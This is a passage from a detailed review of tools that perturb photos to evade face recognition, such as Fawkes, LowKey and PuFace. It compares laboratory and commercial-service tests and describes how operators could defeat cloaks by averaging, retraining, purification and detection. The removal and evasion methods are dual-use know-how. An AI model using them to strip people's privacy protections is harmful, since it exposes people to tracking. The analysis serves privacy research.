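Because the mask is constant, the operator could also try to remove it. Chow and colleagues present removability as a feature because a user can give the mask to a trusted service, which adds or subtracts it to undo the protection. For one actress, recognition accuracy averaged 6.8% on masked photos and returned to 100% after they removed the exact mask. Trying to undo the protection with a wrong mask lowered accuracy to 1.1%.

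They argue that an operator can't reproduce the mask, because that would require the same clean photos and the same random numbers. This rules out only running the program again, and an operator could instead try to estimate the mask from the photos that carry it. Neither Chow and colleagues nor Yahn and colleagues tested this, so the idea that it could work is an inference.

Suppose an operator collects *N* masked photos from one profile, aligns them and subtracts from each photo a smoothed copy of itself. This leaves the photo's fine detail plus the fine part of the mask. The detail changes from photo to photo while the mask stays the same, so averaging shrinks the detail by a factor of √*N* and leaves the mask. If the detail at a pixel typically varies by 10 out of 255 and the mask is 8, averaging 25 photos gives an estimate of the mask with an error of about 2. The operator only needs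 to know that the photos show the same person, not who that person is.

The estimate of the mask doesn't have to be exact. If it equals the mask plus an error *e*, subtracting it from the masked photo leaves the clean photo minus *e*. Since *e* wasn't optimized to mislead the network, it should move the embedding much less than a mask of the same size would.

Real photos would make the task harder than this calculation suggests, so the figure of twenty-five photos is only an illustration. Alice's eyebrows are in roughly the same place in every aligned photo, so they don't average out, and subtracting the estimate would remove some of her features. The method would also miss the smooth parts of the mask, and averaging would blur the pattern if the operator's software crops faces differently.

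Similar removal works on watermarks, which are faint patterns that mark an image's origin. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) reports that averaging many images reveals watermarks that don't depend on the image, and that subtracting the result removes them. Averaging more than 50 images left virtually no visible traces for nearly all methods when the remover had some inside knowledge. Without that knowledge, it took more than 100. For one watermark that adapts to each image, the average converged to zero, so there was no pattern to subtract. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) uses 100 pairs of marked and unmarked images in a similar test. Someone who posts a hundred masked photos gives an operator a sample of that size, although faces resemble one another more than arbitrary images do.

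*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that software can weaken person-specific masks, although it doesn't involve averaging. The researchers passed photos masked by Chameleon through several networks that can restore or translate images. Most of the networks substantially reduced the protection, and one trained with supervision to reverse the masking reduced it most. These preliminary tests were meant to motivate a new tool, and they measured the similarity of embeddings, not how many people a search would have found.

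ARFP, a tool by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, computes a mask that depends on the photo, a secret key and a random number. During training, a second network tries to restore the clean photos, and the network that makes the masks learns to prevent this. ARFP's masks protected people in 96% of searches on average across eight networks and resisted the restoration methods in the test better than Chameleon's did. Zhang, Yang and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee the masks are irreversible. Users who can wait up to a minute per photo can instead use LowKey or Fawkes, which perturb each photo separately.

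## Tests on commercial recognition services

Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ sell face recognition to businesses and government agencies. A customer uploads photos of known people and then submits a new photo, and the service returns a name or similarity scores without revealing its network. Researchers can use these services to test whether perturbations transfer to systems in real use.

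The two best-known tests of Fawkes gave conflicting results. In 2020 Shan and colleagues reported that it hid a person from all three services in every search. Cherepanova and colleagues tested it for their January 2021 LowKey paper and found that Amazon and Microsoft still recognised about three-quarters of the probes. The table shows how often each service matched a clean probe to the right person.

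| Test | Photos in the gallery | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Clean | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Fawkes, normal cloak | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| | Fawkes, robust cloak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cherepanova and colleagues | Clean | 90.5% | 93.7% | – |
| | Fawkes, strongest setting | 74.2% | 77.5% | – |
| | LowKey | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |

Shan and colleagues computed the robust cloak on a network they had also trained on perturbed photos. This training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so a cloak that still changes its embeddings tends to transfer better to other networks.

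LowKey's result on Microsoft is slightly below the 0.19% expected from random guessing among the 530 people in the gallery. The difference between the tools was even larger for Amazon's 50 best candidates, which included the right person in 94.9% of searches for Fawkes users and 2.4% of searches for LowKey users.

### Why the Fawkes results differ

Shan and colleagues took 82 photos of one co-author in varied lighting and poses, uploaded 50 of them to each service and used the other 32 as probes. Cherepanova and colleagues used Fawkes's own code to cloak the gallery photos of 100 celebrities from FaceScrub. Their Amazon gallery also included a million photos of strangers. Microsoft's service requires a name for every photo, so they uploaded photos of only the 530 people in FaceScrub.

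Cherepanova and colleagues criticise the original test because its gallery held only 50 photos. That is unrealistically small, but size alone can't explain the gap between the two tests' results. Photos of strangers can only push a user's photos down a ranked list, so Fawkes should have done better in the larger gallery. Consistent with this, Shan and colleagues' own laboratory tests found that protection rose from 68% when the operator's classifier covered two people to more than 99% when it covered more than six.

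The two teams counted matches differently, which may explain much of the difference between their Amazon results. According to Shan and colleagues, Amazon returns a match only if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. Cherepanova and colleagues instead looked at which gallery photos were closest to the probe. A cloak can push Alice's score below a threshold and still leave her first in a ranked search, so it could protect her in the first test and fail in the second. This explanation doesn't work as well for Microsoft, whose service returns either one name or no match and so probably applied its own threshold in both tests.

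The services may also differ in whether they train on uploaded photos. Fawkes was designed to work against operators who train a classifier on these photos. Microsoft requires customers to run a "training" step before they can search, and both teams took this as a sign that the service trains on the gallery. Amazon compares photos directly, which could explain why the normal cloak worked so much better on Microsoft. But Microsoft still recognised 74.2% of probes in the second test, so training can't explain the gap on that service.

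The remaining possible explanations for the difference are the cloaks, the people and the date. In the original test, Amazon recognised 66% of the probes with the normal cloak and 0% with the robust one. Cherepanova and colleagues' 77.5% is much closer to the normal cloak's result. The public code may have produced cloaks more like the normal ones, although neither team tested this. The original result also comes from a single face, and even for that face, 32 misses in 32 searches are compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 9%.

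### The Amsterdam replication

Janssen and Carton, then students in Amsterdam, repeated the Microsoft test in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* (2021). They used 101 photos of one of themselves, 70 for the gallery and 31 as probes, and added photos of 40 other people. Microsoft's service identified all 31 probes at each of Fawkes's three protection levels. Its average confidence fell from 96.6% with clean gallery photos to 93.1%, 88.9% and 79.3% as the cloaks became stronger, but the lowest confidence for any photo was 74.9%.

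The replication's design is close to the original, with a single person and a similar number of photos, but its result is the opposite. This is strong evidence that gallery size isn't the main reason for the conflicting results on Microsoft's service. When Janssen and Carton added 83 more people to the gallery, the average confidence stayed at 88.9%. A classifier trained to separate 124 people would normally give different scores from one trained to separate 41. It seems more likely that by then Microsoft's service was scoring each person independently, despite the training step.

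Microsoft had also made a significant change to its network, according to a notice from Fawkes's developers dated 28 January 2021 and quoted by Janssen and Carton. The developers' experiments suggested that Microsoft had trained the network to weaken the released version of Fawkes. Cherepanova and colleagues' paper dates from the same month, so they may have tested a different version of the service from the one in the original experiment. Fawkes's developers soon issued a fix but have not updated the tool since May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

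### Decoys on Microsoft's service

Evtimov and colleagues tested decoys on Microsoft's service with the protected people's clean photos still in the gallery, which made protection harder. They computed the decoys on two public FaceNet networks at once and aimed them at the average embedding of each person's photos. With 36 decoys for each clean photo and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the service identified the right person in fewer than 10% of searches.

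Someone with 50 clean photos would need 1,800 decoys to match that ratio. The perturbation budget is also more than 12 times the 0.04 that worked on a known network. Under the same pixel-scaling assumption as before, it allows changes of up to 30 out of 255. Evtimov and colleagues counted both a wrong name and an empty reply as protection. Because the service returns only one name, the test can't show whether the right person would have come second.

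### Face-Off and the effect of larger changes

In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested face verification on the three services, using the confidence score for each pair of photos. Their tool computes a perturbation on a surrogate network and multiplies it by an amplification factor. In August 2018 they perturbed photos of Matt Damon towards Leonardo DiCaprio. With enough amplification, the confidence fell below the match threshold on every service. Face++ was the most resistant, needing a perturbation about twice as large as Microsoft did and more than two and a half times as large as Amazon did.

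Chandrasekaran and colleagues submitted the same images again two years later, in August 2020, five months before the notice about Microsoft. The perturbations still worked on all three services, though to varying degrees, and the researchers concluded that the companies had not added defences. The retest covered one pair of actors, so it can't rule out smaller changes to the services in those two years.

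Another test used six celebrities and perturbed images of each one towards each of the others, giving 30 pairings. The table shows how often the service's top three names still included the right person when the researchers used a method that searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves its goal.

| Amplification | Face++ | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
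| 8.2 | 22% | 6% | 35% |

With projected gradient descent and an amplification of 8.2, the rates fell to 0% on Face++ and Microsoft and 10% on Amazon. But when the team asked people which perturbed photos they would post, it tested amplifications only up to 2.4. Near that level, the services usually still listed the right person. If the only candidates were these six celebrities, three random names would include the right one half the time, so even the 54% rate on Face++ would be hardly better than guessing.

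### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests on Amazon and Face++ are mostly unfavourable to these methods. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared photos before and after protection with Fawkes at its middle setting, OPOM with a budget of 8 out of 255, and AMT-GAN, which adds computer-generated makeup. Most pairs still scored above the match threshold, which was 80 on Amazon and 74 on Face++. AMT-GAN protected best and OPOM worst. The paper also tested images from four other methods, including TIP-IM, on Face++, and all of those images matched.

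Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to updates to the services, but their test can't establish this because they didn't repeat the original experiments. The 100% figure for Fawkes came from tests with robust cloaks and new photos of the person, whereas they compared each protected photo with its own original, a match that is harder to prevent. They also cropped the images for the other four methods from existing pictures, and any recompression in the process could have weakened the perturbations. In addition, they were arguing for a rival tool, which replaces the face with a similar-looking synthetic one. The results still give good reason to doubt that the older success rates will hold.

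*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, published in November 2026, offers a different explanation: laboratory tests often give the network the wrong input. Since 2022 many researchers have shrunk the whole photo, or a box around the face, to the network's input size. Deployed systems align the face and crop it more tightly, so they sample the pixels at different positions and a different scale. A fine pattern that works on one pixel grid can largely disappear when the image is resampled on another.

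Photos that the researchers perturbed by following gradients with momentum dodged recognition 72.0% of the time in the usual laboratory test but only 13.1% of the time on Face++. When the researchers aligned and cropped the same photos in the laboratory, the rate there fell to 13.0%. Two sets of photos with laboratory rates of 100% and 72% had rates of only 18% and 8% on Amazon. Aligned laboratory tests predicted Amazon's results better than the usual tests did, but they were still off by 23.8 percentage points on average, so alignment explains only part of that gap. The rest may come from weak transfer to Amazon's network.

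The same work also offers a partial remedy, which is to include alignment in the program's calculations. This raised protection on Face++ by 27 percentage points for one method and 43 for another. LowKey had included alignment from the start, which may be one reason it did well in 2021. But neither Wang and colleagues nor *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* tested LowKey on a commercial service, so its figures of 0.1% and 0.6% are evidence only about the services as they were in 2021.

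A large enough change can still mislead today's services. *AEGIS* (2025) perturbs three-dimensional avatars of people's faces. Face++ matched all 60 unperturbed avatars to their subjects, with an average confidence of 93.9. After perturbation, the average fell to 33.0 and none matched. However, the budget was 0.2, which is 51 out of 255 if colours run from 0 to 1, and the test used avatars rather than ordinary photos. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports high scores on Face++ and the Chinese service Aliyun, but these measure how closely a protected photo resembles a chosen target. The transfer tests showed that a photo can match the target and still match the user.

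### Face search engines

PimEyes lets anyone upload a face and search for it across the web. In Vice's *Hackers Fool Facial Recognition Into Thinking I’m Mark Zuckerberg*, a reporter sent a photo to the Israeli company Adversa AI, which altered it and sent it back. When the altered photo was uploaded to PimEyes, the search returned pictures of Zuckerberg. The company had not published its method, and a single photo is not enough to estimate a success rate. The demonstration is best read as a vendor's anecdote about a targeted change to a probe, the photo used to search. It provides no evidence about untargeted perturbations or about photos that a search engine has collected.

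The design company Icons8 reported contrary, anecdotal evidence. Its staff cloaked photos with Fawkes 1.0 and submitted them to PimEyes and Google Image Search, both of which identified the person. In this test too, the altered photo was the probe, while Fawkes is mainly meant to protect people by altering the gallery.

PimEyes is good at finding people who have not perturbed their photos. IAPP's *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet* describes a New York Times test in which PimEyes mostly identified journalists correctly, even when they wore sunglasses or a mask or had turned away from the camera. According to the same summary, the results exclude social media sites, so cloaking a profile picture on such a site would do little to change what PimEyes finds unless the picture also appears elsewhere on the web.

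There seems to be no controlled test of cloaked photos on a face search engine from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need many people, clean photos for comparison and control over which photos the engine had indexed. The companies also disclose little. In May 2025, Silverman sent questions to nine services for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (2025). Only a few responded, and some would not say who owns them.

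### Asking a chatbot whether two photos match

BGR suggests that users upload a cloaked photo and its original to ChatGPT or Gemini and ask whether both photos show the same person. BGR reports no results, and the test would be poor. The photos share clothes, background and pose, so a chatbot could answer yes without comparing the faces. If it answers no, it may just be bad at matching faces.

Researchers have tested how well models that accept images can match faces, but without cloaks. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) found that these models often struggle to verify whether two photos show the same person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) asked nine openly available models to score the similarity of pairs of photos from 0 to 1. Neither paper establishes what the strongest current chatbots can do. *Towards Zero-Shot Differential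 Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing altered photos. It asked ChatGPT-4o and Gemini about morphs, which blend the faces of two people, and found a considerable risk that they would accept a morph as the same person. Unlike a cloak, however, a morph is meant to keep matching.

A sound test would compare the chatbot's answers for three kinds of pairs: two different clean photos of Alice, a clean and a cloaked photo of her taken on different occasions, and a photo of Alice with one of a similar-looking stranger. The cloak works only if the chatbot usually says that the first kind of pair shows the same person and that the other two kinds don't. Even then, the result wouldn't show that the cloak works against a search engine that compares embeddings.

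### How far a result on a closed service carries

A match is more informative than a miss. If a service recognises Alice in her cloaked photos, she knows the cloak has failed against at least one real system. If it doesn't recognise her, the reason could be a large embedding error, a strict threshold or a detector that found no face, and she can't tell which. Only a large embedding error is likely to help her against another operator.

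A protection rate partly reflects how strict the service is. Testers can estimate that strictness by submitting clean photos of the same person and photos of strangers. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* tested 300 pairs of strangers on Face++, and 1.7% matched at a threshold that should pass one in a thousand, according to the service's documentation. On Amazon, the researchers found no single threshold that let through 1% of strangers, so they reported a range.

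The tester chooses which photos go into these services' galleries, whereas Clearview AI, one of the operators that many users worry about, probably has clean photos of many of them. Clearview had collected more than three billion photos by 2020, and none of the tests above used its system. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also point out that querying a service can mean giving it the original face that the user wanted to protect.

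Comparisons between tools are more reliable than individual protection rates if testers run both tools on the same photos, on the same service and at about the same time. The service's hidden network, cropping and threshold are then the same for both, so they can't explain the difference in results. LowKey's advantage over Fawkes in 2021 is therefore firmer evidence than either tool's protection rate, though the advantage could be smaller or larger on 2026 services.

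## Tests against later and adapted recognisers

Once an operator has copied a posted photo, the user can no longer change the perturbation in it, but the operator can go on changing the network. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this makes perturbing posted photos a losing strategy, however good the tool. In most laboratory tests each side moves once. The user perturbs the photos, the operator builds a recogniser from them, and a search with a clean photo decides who wins. Outside the laboratory, people keep posting and operators keep scraping, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds:

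1. The user posts new photos, perturbed with whatever tool she has at the time.
2. The operator adds them to the photos from all earlier rounds.
3. The operator chooses a network, and also which of the collected photos to use.
4. Someone searches with a new, clean photo of the user.

Both sides can change their methods, but photos already posted stay as they are. Suppose Alice posts 50 perturbed photos in 2026, and in 2028 the operator finds a network that still recognises her in them. She switches to a stronger tool, which defeats the new network as well. The operator can leave out her newer photos and match probes against the 50 old ones, for as long as her face stays much the same.

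Alice's perturbation therefore has to work on every network the operator tries, because the operator needs to succeed only once. If each year brought a 10% chance of a network that resists the perturbation, the chance of it protecting her for ten years would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. (The 10% is invented, and real chances would not be independent from year to year.) Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore say there can be no arms race, in which each new defence meets a new attack, since a better tool protects only the photos that people have not yet posted.

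The argument assumes that operators eventually get a network that resists old perturbations. They could train one against the tool or wait for the field to produce a better one.

### Retraining on perturbed photos

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools with the same 530 people from FaceScrub and the same nearest-photo search as in their test of a single clean photo. They protected 20 people, one at a time, and this time perturbed every gallery photo of the protected person, using each tool's strongest setting.

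To adapt, an operator needs only a copy of the tool or access to a website that runs it. In the experiment, the operator took photos of 265 other people, ran them through two versions of Fawkes and through LowKey, and gave each person's clean and perturbed photos the same name. The operator then continued training an existing network, WebFace, on this mixture for 500 steps of 32 photos each, a total of only 16,000 photos, counting repeats.

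Before this extra training, searches for protected people failed 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, they failed no more often for protected people than for the average person. The retrained network also resisted all three tools on PubFig, a second photo collection covering 150 celebrities, although its training had included none of PubFig's photos.

Resisting a fixed perturbation is easier than resisting adversarial examples in general. To do the latter, a network has to withstand perturbations computed on the network itself, so it must become less sensitive in every direction. Here the perturbations are already in the photos, so the operator only has to make *J*δ (in the notation of the theory section) small for the kinds of δ that the tool produces, and doesn't have to reduce the network's other sensitivities.

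Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection regardless of how the operator trains its network. They tested operators who start from an existing network and operators who train from scratch, but none who deliberately train on clean and cloaked photos of the same people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that an operator could also train on such photos by accident. If many users forget to cloak some of their photos, or their friends post clean ones, a scraper collects both kinds under the same names.

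### Detecting cloaks

The operator can also train a program to recognise perturbed photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on clean and perturbed photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 other people. For LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting, it reached 99.8% precision (the share of flagged photos that were perturbed) and 99.8% recall (the share of perturbed photos that it flagged). At Fawkes's weakest setting, recall was 98.4%.

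A detector trained on photos altered by one tool may miss photos altered by another. One trained on Fawkes photos found 99.8% of LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey photos found only 43.9% of Fawkes photos and flagged no clean ones.

Half of the test photos were perturbed, so the precision is higher than it would be on the open web. With equal numbers of perturbed and clean photos, a precision and recall of 99.8% imply that the detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of clean photos. If one photo in 1,000 were perturbed, a million photos would yield about 1,000 correct flags and 2,000 false ones, so only a third of the flagged photos would be perturbed. This hardly matters to an operator who discards flagged photos, who would lose only 0.2% of the clean ones. It matters more if someone wants to single out people who are trying to hide, a risk that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention. But that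 person could look for profiles with many flagged photos. If the errors were independent, only about one clean profile in 100,000 would have three or more flags among 20 photos. The errors may well not be independent, because one person's camera or beauty filter could trigger the detector every time.

Discarding cloaked photos helps the operator find people who also have uncloaked ones in the collection. If Alice has cloaked all of her photos, discarding them removes her from the gallery, which is what she wanted. To find her, the operator has to use the cloaked photos.

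### Removing the perturbation

One way to do so is purification, in which a program restores each photo to nearly its clean state before the recognition network processes it. The operator can keep its existing recognition network and purify photos it collected years ago. In *FaceGuard* (2020), a purifying network estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the photo. This network is trained to make the photo match the person again while changing as little as possible.

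Wen (2024), in *PuFace*, designed a purifier specifically for cloaks. It is a network of 30 layers that takes in a photo and puts out a cleaned version, P(*x*). Wen trained it on 10,000 pairs of clean and Fawkes-cloaked photos, with the cloak δ amplified five times, to minimise

‖P(*x* + 5δ) − *x*‖² + ‖*f*(P(*x* + 5δ)) − *f*(*x*)‖₁

with both terms averaged over their entries. The first term compares the pixels of the purified photo with those of the original. The second compares their embeddings, using the sum of absolute differences and a network, MagFace, that neither Fawkes nor LowKey uses. The operator runs every photo through the purifier, so it doesn't need a detector.

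The table shows protection rates when the operator searches for the nearest photo. The third column gives the lowest rate across four general-purpose purifiers.

| Operator's network and cloak | No purifier | Best general-purpose purifier | PuFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, Fawkes | 97.4% | 78.8% | 3.3% |
| VGGFace2, LowKey | 77.8% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| ArcFace, Fawkes | 19.5% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| ArcFace, LowKey | 91.2% | 74.1% | 21.7% |

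PuFace reduced the average protection rate from 69.84% to 7.61% across these combinations and eight others in which the operator trained a classifier instead. It barely affected the recognition of other people. The purifier was trained only on Fawkes cloaks, but it also worked on LowKey's. Some protection remained, mainly where the tool had computed its cloaks on the same kind of network that the operator used, as LowKey does with ArcFace.

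Wen did all this on a personal computer with one graphics card. The poor results of the general-purpose purifiers suggest that an operator unaware of cloaks would gain less from routine clean-up. The experiment didn't include cloaks designed to survive PuFace. A user could probably compute such a cloak if she had a copy of the purifier, but she would need that copy before she posted the photo.

The operator can also add noise to the photo over several steps, which drowns out the perturbation, and then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes how protection tools that use a diffusion model to alter a face can also lose part of the protective change during denoising, and proposes a method that reduces this loss.

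### Waiting for a better network

An operator who waits for newer recognisers doesn't need to know that cloaks exist. To test how well perturbations work on later networks, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues first used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos of objects, because researchers have published many classifiers for it over the years. They computed perturbations of up to 16 out of 255 on four leading networks from 2015 and tested them on later ones. The table shows how often the correct label ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five.

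| Network | Published | First guess, clean | First guess, perturbed | First five, clean | First five, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 93% | 36% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 95% | 58% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 98% | 79% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | March 2019 | 79% | 29% | 94% | 61% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 97% | 86% |

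The perturbations were clearly weaker against later networks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call them near-ineffective there, which is fair for accuracy within the first five guesses, but ViT-16's first-guess accuracy still fell by 26 percentage points. The 2019 network in the table was also much less resistant than the 2018 one. An operator who waits therefore can't count on every new network being more resistant, but only has to find one that is.

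The results for faces are less clearly about age.

| Tool | Networks it worked on | Networks it failed on |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, on which it computes its cloaks | All the others tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M, VGG-Face, FaceNet, ArcFace | MagFace, CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the standard face networks, including MagFace | CLIP |

Fawkes 0.3 failed on networks older than the tool, so the problem was that its perturbations transferred poorly to other networks. MagFace came out in March 2021, eight months after the first version of Fawkes but a month before version 1.0, so MagFace's resistance to version 1.0 cannot be explained by later advances either. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images and their captions, appeared in the same month as LowKey.

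CLIP also had to be adapted before it was both accurate and resistant to LowKey. Used as a face recogniser, the original network got only 83% of clean searches right, and 29% of searches for LowKey users failed. Further training on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then averaged the weights of the two versions, with 60% from the retrained one. This mixture got 92% of clean searches right. LowKey still doubled its failure rate, from 8% to 16%, but the operator found LowKey users in five searches out of six. The network never trained on cloaked photos, but an operator could confirm that the 60% mixture resists LowKey only by testing it on LowKey photos, which an operator who merely waits would not do.

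These face experiments show less about how cloaks age than about the operator's choice of network. An operator can try several networks on the same stored photos, and a cloak that defeats most of them may fail against one. This is enough to support the argument, which depends on the operator choosing after the user has posted. That order also explains why users of the first Fawkes couldn't regain their protection by switching to version 1.0. With the old cloak still on half of their photos, only 6% of searches failed.

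### Using two networks at once

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show that operators can find the few people who use cloaks without giving up accuracy for everyone. The operator can run MagFace together with a resistant network and show an investigator the top result from each. MagFace alone put the right person first in 96.6% of clean searches, and its first two results included the right person in 96.8% of searches. Showing one result from each network worked much better than showing MagFace's first two, because the two networks make different mistakes.

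An automated system can run MagFace first and use the resistant network only when MagFace finds no close match. This works especially well against untargeted perturbations, which push a gallery photo's embedding far from the true one and usually far from everyone else's too. A clean probe of Alice then has no close match, and the low score triggers the second network. With the threshold that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues chose, fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both networks.

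Users could respond with targeted perturbations. If Bob perturbs his photos so that their embeddings land near Alice's clean ones, a probe of Alice matches Bob with a high score and the system stops there. The decoys that Evtimov and colleagues proposed rely on the same kind of cooperation. The operator can then run a cloak detector on the matched gallery photo and use the second network if the detector flags it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this sequence is a short arms race, but argue that users still lose it because they would have to coordinate and fool the detector before knowing that the operator had one.

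### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues made a broader case that perturbations cannot reliably protect faces. They give four reasons:

- Operators keep updating their networks, so a weakness that works today may disappear.
- Networks differ so much that no perturbation can defeat all of them.
- Social networks compress and resize photos, which can destroy the perturbation.
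- The usual objective limits visible change first and then seeks as much protection as that limit allows, although most people would lose more from being identified than from a slightly worse photo.

The first is the waiting argument again. The second is very hard to meet, because even if a user cares about only a few operators, each could use many networks over many years. For the third, Wang and colleagues used 100 photos whose perturbations had strongly changed the identity according to FaceNet and another network. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) and random noise clearly weakened Fawkes and the shared masks of OPOM. AMT-GAN's makeup survived compression, and noise weakened it only slightly. The noise was heavy, though. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it typically changed them by about 25 out of 255, three times OPOM's cap. Wang and colleagues did not test LowKey, whose perturbations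 survived compression and blur well in 2021.

The fourth reason is a criticism of how people set up the problem. Users could reverse the setup by requiring the similarity to fall below a threshold and then minimising the visible change. But they can enforce that requirement only on networks they have, so this doesn't help against a network that appears later.

A deeper reason to expect waiting to work is that if friends can recognise Alice from her perturbed face alone, the photo still contains the information that identifies her, and a better network could learn to use it. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using synthetic faces, and rely on friends to recognise her partly from her hair, clothes and build. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about perturbations. They note that networks have remained vulnerable to adversarial examples through a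 decade of new designs, and they expect this to continue as long as developers train networks by following gradients. Both views can be right. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP remains vulnerable to new perturbations computed on it, but an operator with Alice's old photos only needs a network that resists the perturbations she used.

Zhang and colleagues largely agree that the protector moves first. They write that the protector can't adjust the signal after release, and that claims of protection most often fail when an operator knows the method and adapts to it. Researchers still test most protections against operators who adapt weakly or not at all. Changes that look natural, such as makeup, resist noise removal better than pixel patterns do, but the operator can still switch networks or learn to detect the change.

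*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* provides the most direct recent comparison of older and newer networks. It first tested perturbations on four networks from 2016 to 2019, each time excluding the tested network from the surrogates. It then ran the same files through three newer networks, whose training datasets come from papers published in 2021 and 2022. Both tests used realistic alignment and cropping. The table shows how often the perturbed photo no longer matched its original, at thresholds where one in a hundred pairs of photos of different people would count as a match.

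| Perturbation | Networks from 2016–2019 | Newer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with momentum | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| The same, computed through the alignment step | 74.6% | 47.3% |
| Method that decides where to spend the budget | 86.0% | 35.1% |
| The same, computed through the alignment step | 98.2% | 83.9% |

Every method did worse on the newer networks, and the weakest almost stopped working. But the best one still succeeded in more than four out of five cases, so perturbations computed on old networks don't necessarily fail on networks a few years newer. Part of the difference may be due to the older networks resembling the surrogates more, rather than to age.

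This test used new perturbations, and there seems to be no published test of Fawkes or LowKey cloaks on the leading recognisers of 2026. *AuraMask* (2026) develops filters meant to look attractive and compares them with both tools, but it does so on ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet, which are all older than the tools. The closest substitute is Wang and colleagues' test on Amazon and Face++, in which most photos cloaked with Fawkes still matched their originals.

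### Secret randomness

Retraining works because the operator can produce the same kind of perturbation as the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a tool might prevent this by giving each user secret randomness, so that training a model to resist one person's perturbations doesn't help it resist another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem.

Adding randomness does not by itself protect a cloak from a network retrained on cloaked photos. Fawkes 1.0 chooses at random among several networks when it computes a cloak, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). An operator who runs the program on thousands of photos gets the same range of random choices, and the retrained network in the experiment resisted Fawkes 1.0 along with the other tools. A secret key for each user has the same weakness if the operator can generate its own keys and train on the results.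 For keys to work, the perturbations they produce would have to differ so much that a network could learn to ignore thousands of them and still be misled by one made with a key it had not seen.

The evidence on whether this is possible is mixed. A small perturbation moves the embedding far only along directions to which the network is sensitive, so perturbations from different keys are likely to overlap. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted their search many times on object and digit classifiers, they found strong perturbations at nearly right angles to one another. Even a successful design would block only retraining and perhaps purification. An operator could still wait for a network that ignores such patterns, or use a clean photo that someone else posted.

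### When the user moves last

When the user perturbs the probe instead of the gallery, the order of moves reverses, because the operator has already chosen a network and the user can adapt to it. Florian Tramèr, one of Radiya-Dixit's co-authors, gave the example of face recognition at an airport in an interview with the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. A traveller who knows about the system can return each year with a better mask.

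This advantage depends on the operator deciding on the spot. If the airport only checks faces as people walk past, a miss is final. If it stores the video, the traveller can no longer change the recorded mask, and a later network can search the footage. The same applies to a perturbed photo on an anonymous profile, which an operator can copy today and use as a probe later. The traveller also needs to know whether the last mask worked, and cannot tell if the camera logs names silently.

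### The dispute over an arms race

Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan, who helped develop Fawkes, accept much of this criticism. They told the Chicago Maroon that there would always be a new recogniser that could beat their latest cloak, but defended the tool by saying, "We're increasing the costs for an attacker." They also argued that nobody makes progress unless someone proposes imperfect ideas first.

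They have answered each setback with an update. When Microsoft's service began to recognise cloaked faces in early 2021, they released a fix, and the University of Chicago described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the two. The same laboratory later took this approach with Glaze, a tool that perturbs artworks so that image generators can't imitate an artist's style. When Tramèr and others published a paper on defeating such tools, the Glaze Project pointed to the stronger protection of version 2.1.

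Both sides kept improving, as in an arms race, but updating a cloak can't change photos that an operator has already copied. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can protect the people in those photos. The claim about costs is harder to dismiss because it depends on the operator. A stalker who downloads a standard network and doesn't know about cloaks may never defeat one, but a company that searches billions of photos can retrain a network or build a purifier once and apply it to everyone. Researchers did this in experiments with a few hundred people's photos and a single graphics card.

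## Trials with people: worn patterns, visible changes and unequal protection

For people whose clean photos are already in a gallery, the only protection from somebody else's camera is what they wear or paint on their faces.

### What a camera adds

Stripes painted on a face bend and partly disappear when the head turns, a warm lamp shifts every colour, and at a distance fine detail merges into single pixels. The standard way to prepare for this, called expectation over transformation, uses the same kind of random changes that help perturbations transfer, and adds changes of lighting. With T for these changes, the program maximises the average embedding error:

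maximise E_T ‖*f*(T(*x* + δ)) − *f*(*x*)‖²

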